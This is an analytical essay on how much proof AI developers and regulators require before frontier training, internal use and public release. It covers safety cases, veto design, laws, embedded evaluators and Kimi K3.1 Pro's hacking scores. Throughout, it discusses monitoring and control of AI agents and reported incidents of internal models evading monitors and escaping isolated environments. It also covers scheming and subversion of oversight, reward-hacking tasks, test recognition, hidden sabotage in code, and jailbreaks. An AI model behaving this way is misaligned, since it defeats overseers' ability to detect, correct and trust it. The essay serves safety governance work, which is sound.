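Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the documents a training team should produce. It says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of ability brings complications that nobody saw at the last one.

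The documents should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the environment contains it, and how monitors watch it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the checks in more detail. Agents look for and fix flawed training tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. Researchers track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what the agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

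Once the case is written, someone outside the authoring team writes a "dissent report" that describes any holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time during training, the affected run pauses automatically. Staff also need a plan for pausing every related run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

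Developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers, so a flaw in one model can spread to others. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and undo its effects. If it can't, wrongly approving a run risks more damage than that one model could do by itself.

OpenAI described all this as work in progress, and the guidelines contain no numerical standard. Suppose the training team estimates a 1% chance of a serious escape and the dissent report estimates 15%. The team has to reply, but the guidelines give the reviewers no limit on how much disagreement may remain when the run starts.

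To set a number, the reviewers would have to decide which losses from refusal count towards R. Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, the company may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity when making safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Lost sales therefore shouldn't count unless they set back that mission. Excluding them would make R smaller and the required probability higher than in an ordinary commercial calculation.

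### What a veto says about the burden

The way a veto works determines who has the burden of persuasion. If all three reviewers must approve the run before it starts, the burden is on the training team, because one undecided reviewer is enough to stop it. If the run goes ahead unless somebody says no, an undecided reviewer lets it through, and the burden falls on whoever has doubts.

The guidelines suggest the stricter reading, because the team has to submit a case and get it through the review. But without a stated standard, a reviewer might reasonably veto only the runs that look dangerous and allow those that haven't been shown to be safe. NASA's managers similarly expected engineers to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. OpenAI could prevent this by telling each reviewer to veto any run unless they are, say, 95% sure of the safety claim. Its rules for alerts are already clearer,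 since an unanswered alert stops the run even if nobody has proved danger.

Giving several people a veto raises the effective standard to that of the strictest reviewer. If they agree on the evidence but privately require 90%, 95% and 99% confidence that a run is safe, the run needs 99%. Extra reviewers can also catch mistakes. Suppose each reviewer would veto 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones, and 80% of proposed runs are safe. A run that gets past one reviewer is 90% likely to be safe. If it gets past three who judge independently, the probability is about 98%, but the three will also block 27% of the safe runs.

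The reviewers won't be fully independent, because they read the same documents and work for the same company. If they all make the same mistakes, three vetoes are no better than one and the figure stays at 90%. If the dissent report's author looks at evidence the training team didn't choose, the report may therefore add more than a third veto would.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, gave safety advisers less power. An internal advisory group recommended safeguards, which the company's leaders could approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. A safety head with a veto doesn't have to persuade the chief scientist. But the company chooses the safety head, and the more power the post has, the more tempting it is to appoint somebody who will rarely use it.

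### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The following week, the three wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

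They also answer several allegations. They deny leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say their contacts with outside organizations were part of their jobs. They write that Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. The letter doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, so it isn't enough to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

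Their warning about fear matters for the guidelines even if the company had good reasons. Suppose 20% of safety cases have a serious flaw, and people who write dissent reports never invent one. If a confident author reports 80% of the real flaws, a case whose report identifies no serious flaw still has about a 5% chance of having one. If a frightened author reports only 40% of them, the chance is about 13%. The senior reviewers would see the same clean report either way and might not know which kind of author wrote it.

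The letter also asks OpenAI to honour its promise to give outside auditors access like that of employees, and to keep its models monitorable. Monitors get much of their information from a model's written reasoning. Korbak had been investigating why that reasoning had become less useful for monitoring in Astra-class models. If the decline continues, the same monitor will give weaker support to the safety case for the next run than it gave for the last. The training team therefore can't reuse the monitor's detection rate from an older model.

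### What California nearly required before training

OpenAI wrote its own guidelines and can change them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed legal duties on developers before they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing over $100 million. They would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. They would not have needed the state's permission to begin, so the bill was less strict than a licensing requirement.

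As introduced, the bill would have exempted developers from most of its duties if they determined before training that they could reasonably exclude dangerous abilities, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. This was an inability argument about a model that didn't exist yet. It might have worked for a model expected to be weaker than ones already in use, but hardly for one meant to be the most capable in the world.

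Later drafts required the developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. The Atomic Energy Commission had used the same phrase when it let a company build a reactor before proving the final design safe. In August 2024, legislators replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk.

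Reasonable assurance depends on the evidence that a model is safe, while reasonable care depends on what the developer did. If a developer takes every precaution that a sensible company would, and its experts still think there is a 30% chance that the model will be unreasonably dangerous, it does not have reasonable assurance. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, and a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have gone ahead with that much doubt. Courts have long experience with reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence, so the change from assurance to care made the duty more familiar, but it also made it easier for a developer to meet the duty without showing that its model was safe.

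The two versions differed less than their wording suggests, because both referred to unreasonable risk and neither gave a number. Under either version, the state's attorney general would have had to bring a case and prove a violation. Other amendments in August also limited when the attorney general could seek penalties before any harm had happened.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether anyone would use them in risky settings. That is a fair complaint about deployment rules, but a model's cost and size are among the few things known about it before training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet California's current law and the European Union's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The assessments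 don't cover models that are still in training and haven't been deployed.

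## Using a model inside the company

A model's first real users are usually its developer's own staff. There are a few thousand of them, while a public service may have hundreds of millions of users. Having fewer users greatly reduces the risk of misuse, because a large enough crowd will include people who want help with a cyberattack, but it does much less to reduce the harm a model can do through its own access. The smaller number of users therefore may not justify much weaker proof of safety for internal use.

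Customers typically connect a model to their own files, while an AI company may let the same model edit the company's code, run experiments, write training data and grade the answers of the model that will replace it. The internal copy may also lack safeguards that the company adds before release, and outsiders can't report its strange behaviour because they don't see it.

A company can quickly cut off its staff's access to an internal model, and using the model can expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where both happened. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This kind of learning can justify a slightly lower standard of proof, because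 it changed what the company did next. But the failures also show that the tests OpenAI relied on before internal use had gaps, and staff could learn only from the failures they noticed.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo its work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day to the company's code, one change in 10,000 contains a hidden weakness, and staff read one change in 20. After 60 days, the agent will have added about six weaknesses, and staff will probably have read none of them. The company can switch the agent off in seconds, but to find the weaknesses it has to search through 60,000 changes.

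### Permissions, autonomy, monitoring and reversibility

Internal use ranges from a chatbot that summarizes meetings to an agent that runs the company's research, so a company needs to set a standard of proof for each use.

| Fact about the use | Raises the required probability | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The model can change weights, training data or security settings | It can read a few files and can't reach the internet |
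| Autonomy | It works for days between human checks | A person approves every important action |
| Monitoring | Monitors see part of its work, and staff read the alerts later | Monitors see all of its work and can block an action |
| Reversibility | Its work goes into later models or leaves the company | Staff can restore everything from a backup |

Reviewers should check the model's permissions first, because those permissions can undermine the other protections. Monitoring and backups offer little protection if the model can edit the monitor or delete the backups.

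A company can easily make the mistake of counting its monitoring twice, once as support for the safety claim and again as a reason to expect less harm if the claim is false. Suppose undetected sabotage would do 999 units of harm, wrongly refusing to use the model would do 1, and monitors stop nine attempts in ten. If the claim is that the model won't attempt sabotage, the monitors reduce the expected harm from a false claim to about 100 units, and the claim must be at least 99% likely to be true. If the claim is that the monitors will stop any sabotage, it is false only when they have failed, so the harm is the full 999 units and the claim must be at least 99.9% likely to be true.

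### Apollo Research's argument for governing internal use

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that internal use appeared to be ungoverned. The report defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Apollo argued that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The leading company could use such a model to extend its lead, and would have a reason to keep it from competitors. Apollo therefore expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside their companies, possibly for as long as they were in use.

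Rules that apply only at release would never cover a model that is only used internally. It is too early to tell how common such models will become. OpenAI has at least one, but it also put Astra on sale despite the model's Critical rating for cyberattacks. Internal use is worth examining either way, because a model can do damage inside the company before its release.

Stix and her co-authors concentrate on two dangers. One is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming model for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. The model could then gain access and resources without anyone noticing, and influence later models. The other is that rapid AI progress inside one company gives it power that governments can't see or check, harming democratic institutions.

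A safety case is much better suited to the danger of a model scheming than to the danger of the company itself becoming too powerful. To address scheming, the company can test the model, restrict it and ask a sceptic to attack the argument that it is safe. When the danger is the company's own power, the company is judging its own conduct, and its leaders may even count the extra power as a benefit. Someone outside the company would have to see the evidence and have some say in the decision, because more convincing test results wouldn't solve this problem.

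Stix and colleagues compare AI with dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which can also spread quickly and irreversibly. Rules in these fields commonly restrict who may handle a substance inside an organization and require risk assessments and disclosure. The comparison suggests that regulating an organization's internal work is not unusual. It is less helpful for working out how to regulate AI, because an AI model, unlike a chemical, could give another model access to the company's systems.

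They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use and set rules for who may use a model and for what. They also recommend an oversight board for internal deployment, supported by a separate team, and joint emergency planning with governments. Companies would tell selected government agencies about a system's abilities and safeguards before staff start using it. These procedures are sensible, but they don't specify how convincing the results of the scheming tests must be, so a board could follow all of them and still approve a model that is only 60% likely to be safe.

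Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the public knew very little about how companies used their models internally, so they based much of their argument on incentives and imagined scenarios. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organization GovAI, adds evidence from incidents in which internal models evaded monitoring, escaped from isolated environments and reached the internet. These incidents are good evidence that companies' internal controls can fail, but weaker evidence for the scheming scenario, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals over a long period.

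### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced *Risk Reports*, which are supposed to quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Covering the models together makes sense for internal use, since several models may work on the same code or check each other's output. The policy also provides for updates on individual models between reports. The chief executive and one other officer still make the final judgment. Since April, however, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, has been able to request an outside review of a report. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval.

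A report on models already in use can't by itself be a condition for starting to use them. Anthropic's previous policy came closer to setting such a condition. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

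That promise avoided an argument about whether the model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic had to produce the analysis either way. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. That phrase doesn't give a limit on the risk or how confident Anthropic was that the risk fell below one, so a board that requires 99% confidence in a stated limit couldn't tell whether the model met its standard.

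OpenAI's April 2025 framework bases the timing of safeguards on a model's capability level. For a model at the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. For a model at the Critical level, it must do so during development, even if it plans to keep the model in-house.

According to its November 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI relies on isolated environments to contain models during research. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. This order is sensible because staff can't get much work out of a fully isolated model. But giving the model more access removes some of the evidence for safety, and alignment tests have to make up for it. Those tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognize them.

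Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards requiring a full safety case before internal use. It already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had crossed its capability thresholds. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had crossed its thresholds for AI research.

The rule's "large-scale" test may be the wrong one, because a single agent with access to training data could do serious damage. The rule also depends on a finding that the model has crossed a threshold, and the company may not be able to tell whether it has. A safety case helps only if it describes the use that somebody is approving, and DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't describe that use clearly.

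### Waiting before internal use

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Amodei called the wait "a control rod" that would keep AI from speeding up its own development too much.

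Gould and Bostock put these waits into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock present this as a disappointment, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. For a safety reviewer, it is partly good news. If their estimate is right, wrongly holding back a safe model for two months costs relatively little, which supports a high standard for internal research use. (Someone who expects superintelligence to save millions of lives a year would still count four months as a heavy cost.)

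A wait also gives the company time to test, but setting a number of days doesn't set a standard for the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and testing finds half of such flaws in the first 30 days and half of the remainder in the next 30. If testing finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is about 7.4% after 14 days and about 2.7% after 60. A company that requires 95% confidence that the model has no such flaw should therefore refuse to use it at 14 days, even though the tests have found nothing wrong. If its testers worked twice as fast, the company would reach the 60-day level of confidence in 30 days.

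A fixed period does have the advantage that outsiders can check whether a company observed it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to make this easier. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, since some problems with more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a particular version for a particular purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

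The developer could keep training the model during the wait. A ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, which is a good reason to avoid one. But if training changes the model much, evidence from the submitted version may not apply to the new one. The developer would need to show that the two versions are similar or restart the waiting period.

### What the law requires

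California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

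Once a model is in use, the company must send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

SB 53 mainly creates a burden of production. The company has to explain its process and hand over summaries, but it doesn't need the state's agreement before staff start using a model, and it can set its own standard of proof. If a summary reports that the evidence is inconclusive, the law doesn't stop the company from continuing. But a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, so a framework that promised 95% confidence before internal use would have some legal force. The law gives companies little reason to write anything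 that specific. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, adds a yearly outside audit, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is easier to establish than whether its models are safe.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. SB 53, by contrast, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It deals with internal use separately, so a model that only employees use doesn't need the public report required for a release.

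It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to its preamble, the duties also shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

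The preamble can also support the opposite reading. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe, or trains the model behind it, the company's use of it may well be essential to that product. This seems the better reading for a model that does most of the work on its successor, but it is hard to defend for one that only helps staff with their email. The uncertainty favours the developer, because a regulator that wants evidence about an unreleased model must first argue that the Act covers it.

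| Rule | Before internal use | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before use in AI research | |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | | Reports on deployed models, with updates |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards during development for Critical models | The same safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 rule | Safety case for large-scale use above a research threshold | |
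| California's SB 53 | Review under the company's own framework | Regular summaries and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Disputed for unreleased models | Disputed for unreleased models |

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. These tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal agents or what staff do when an alarm goes off. In an *embedded evaluation*, outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

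The first attempts were small. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Finding that many so quickly suggests that Anthropic's staff had been missing problems an outsider could find. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to some of the relevant data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

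Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside companies continuously, examining how each company monitors its agents, what it lets them do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and serious concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies will worry about trade secrets, legal trouble and the time involved, and suggest supervision, vetting and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor.

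The rule on access is the part of the proposal that matters most for the burden of proof. Evaluators should get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell them the reason. The engineers who wanted pictures of the shuttle Columbia's wing instead had to justify their request.

Apollo Research takes a narrower approach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. A companion post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern *subversion*, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

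- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about internal deployment can support a decision to continue internal use or to release the model, but not the decision to begin internal use, because there is nothing to examine at that point. It also depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempted subversion once, and monitors cover 90% of its work and detect 80% of attempts there. If they report nothing, there is still a 3% chance that the model made an attempt. If an evaluator then discovers that the monitors cover only half of the work, the chance rises to about 6%, and the claim no longer meets a 95% standard even though the logs are unchanged.

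The claim that a model "never" attempts subversion is also hard to meet when the model carries out millions of tasks. One clear attempt would make the claim false, so staff would be tempted to record a doubtful case as an innocent mistake. A limit on the rate of attempts would be easier to defend, though a single serious attempt might matter more than the rate.

Testing stated claims makes it harder for a company to hide behind vague assurances. But evaluators may not look for dangers that no claim mentions, so the broad access that Charnock and colleagues want is a useful complement. An evaluator may also be unable to either verify or falsify a claim. If the company can then carry on as before, the burden of persuasion is on the evaluator.

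In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining training, tests and internal deployment for signs of subversion, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work.

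Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail about the terms of its own six-week pilot. Transluce's staff will study OpenAI's alignment tests, the models' unedited reasoning and some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce doesn't consider this access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the work, but it approves the evaluators, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can be less confident in claims that the missing evidence would have tested.

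Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about it. Those findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get results only about models that OpenAI has already released.

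## Releasing a model to the public

A developer knows who uses its model inside the company, but not who uses it after public release. If a public service has 100 million users and one in a million wants help with a serious cyberattack, it has 100 attackers. If each tries 20 times to get past a filter that lets through 1 attempt in 1,000, about two attempts will succeed. If one in a million staff were also attackers, a company with 5,000 staff would have only a 1 in 200 chance of having any. The estimate of two successes is probably too low, because once one attacker finds a phrasing that works, the other 99 can use it.

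Release also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. If criminals use a chatbot to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may have had no dealings with the chatbot's developer, and most of its loss won't appear in the developer's accounts. In the illustrative standards given earlier, wrongly releasing a model through a service caused a loss of 199 units and wrongly refusing caused a loss of 1, so the required probability was 99.5%. If the developer would bear only 9 of the 199 units, through lawsuits and lost customers, but would keep the whole benefit of release, its own interests imply a standard of 90%. It would then accept 10% doubt instead of 0.5%, which is 20 times as much as it should. A reviewer therefore has to count everybody's losses, and has good reason to distrust a standard that the developer derived from its own losses alone.

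### A service and a set of weights

A developer can restrict or withdraw a service, but not weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still reduce the danger after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Releasing a model as a hosted service requires a different safety claim from releasing its weights. For a service, the developer can argue that filters and monitoring will prevent serious harm. For weights, the claim has to stay true after other people have removed the safeguards, retrained the model and connected it to new tools. That rules out most control arguments, so the developer has to show that the model can't do serious harm or that it adds little to the harm people can already do.

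Test scores may not reflect this difference. When American and British government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with closed American models, they switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which TechInformed points out are on in the public versions. An open model that scores the same as a closed one in such a test is equally capable but easier to misuse.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

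The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, as a service on 23 October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the release, promised the full weights by 4 November, and Moonshot published them that day. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during the twelve days between the two releases, but not once the weights were public.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at hacking during training, although the company had not set out to teach it to attack anything. Some of the skill came from security material in the general training data and some from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.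 The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks included. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Few developers publish a comparison like this. It shows that the cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. But if success on one flaw is independent of success on another, an attacker with two suitable flaws to try would still get at least one working attack about 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the cuts.

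For a decision about releasing the weights, 90.5% is also the safer figure, because someone who downloads the model can train it on the security material Moonshot took out, which is widely available. Retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes expensive hardware, which would stop most amateurs but not a government or a rich criminal group. Moonshot could have measured this risk by giving a team a realistic budget and asking it to restore the missing skill.

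Moonshot's main defence of publishing K3.1 Pro is that it is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what the best AI can do. This argument is about *marginal risk*, the risk a developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. But closed models are the wrong comparison, because a criminal whom a closed service would ban gains a lot from a slightly weaker model that nobody can take away.

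The better comparison is with other models that anyone can download, and here Moonshot had some support. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than K3.1 Pro did. Independent tests later pointed the other way. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's results on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. (Neither completed the hardest network.)

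Even a sound marginal-risk argument may not lower the required probability. Suppose publishing an unsafe model does 19 units of net harm a month, and withholding a safe one forgoes 1 unit of net benefit a month. If nobody else would publish a comparable model for a year, the total harm (A) is 228 and the total forgone benefit (R) is 12. If a rival would publish one in three months, A is 57 and R is 3. The required probability is 95% either way, because the rival's release reduces A and R by the same proportion. To justify a lower standard, Moonshot would have to show that other models reduce A by a larger proportion than R, perhaps because criminals already have good enough tools and defenders don't. Moonshot does argue that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

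AISI published its results on 8 December, nearly five weeks after the weights came out. The earlier outside evidence was about K3. NIST, the American standards institute, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. That result was reassuring, but it was out of date after three months and a lot of extra training. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted AISI's plan to run one of its comparisons on K3 "once its weights are publicly released". Testing that waits for the weights comes too late to inform the decision to publish, though it can still help evaluators warn defenders.

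Before releasing the weights, then, Moonshot should have shown how the model performs after hostile retraining and how it compares, in outside tests, with models people can already download. It should also have reported how people misused the service. Twelve days is a short time for this work, and setting the date in advance put pressure on anyone who wanted longer. If Moonshot would have kept the date whatever it found, running the service first added nothing to the safety case for the weights.

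### The European acceptance test

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU, but it sets no acceptable level of risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding this. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

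Under Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers set criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed. The commitment covers development and use as well as release, though it is disputed whether the Act applies to models that stay inside the company. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, before release the developer compares each risk with tiers it defined earlier and works out how far its safeguards reduce the risk. It then adds a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for people getting round the safeguards, and compares the result with the limit it set in advance.

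The margin added for underestimated capability can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a developer's limit is 50 points on a hacking test and its new model scores 38. Suppose also that its earlier models turned out to be 14 points more capable on average than their test scores, because users found better prompts and tools and testers had missed some ability. On that record, the new model's real level is about 52, so it fails for exceeding the limit.

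The margin has to cover the spread of the errors as well as their average. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the chance that the model's true score is below 50 is only 37%. To be 95% sure, the developer needs a margin of about 24 points, so the model would have to score 26 or less. For 99%, the margin is 28 points. The Code calls for an appropriate margin but doesn't specify how sure the developer must be, so two developers with the same test results could choose very different margins and both claim to have followed it.

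A developer that follows the Code may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, so an inconclusive assessment should stop the release. That puts the burden of persuasion on the people who want to release the model. The weakness is that the developer both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. The developer must report on the model to the Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, but doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval.

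The AI Office can challenge the decision afterwards. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can demand new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Most of the burden of proof therefore passes to the regulator once the model is on the market. This may be tolerable for a model offered as a service, which the regulator can still have withdrawn, but a recall order would come too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

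Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had little time to show how lax a developer's criteria can be before it objects.

### Early access for the American government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order then envisaged a limited release to "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order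 Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). It expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing.

Formally, a participating company has only a burden of production. It must hand over the model, but it can still release it if 30 days of testing are inconclusive. Just Security, a legal website, argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no basis in statute.

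The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding how sure the government needs to be or what happens to a model when the government isn't sure.

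### The withdrawal of two Claude models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, so the company switched them off for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

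Accounts differ on why the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions national security concerns and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it was made without formal testing, after an apparent jailbreak report from Amazon. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that Anthropic still hadn't received an explanation when the controls ended. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the administration lifted them after reviewing its security concerns.

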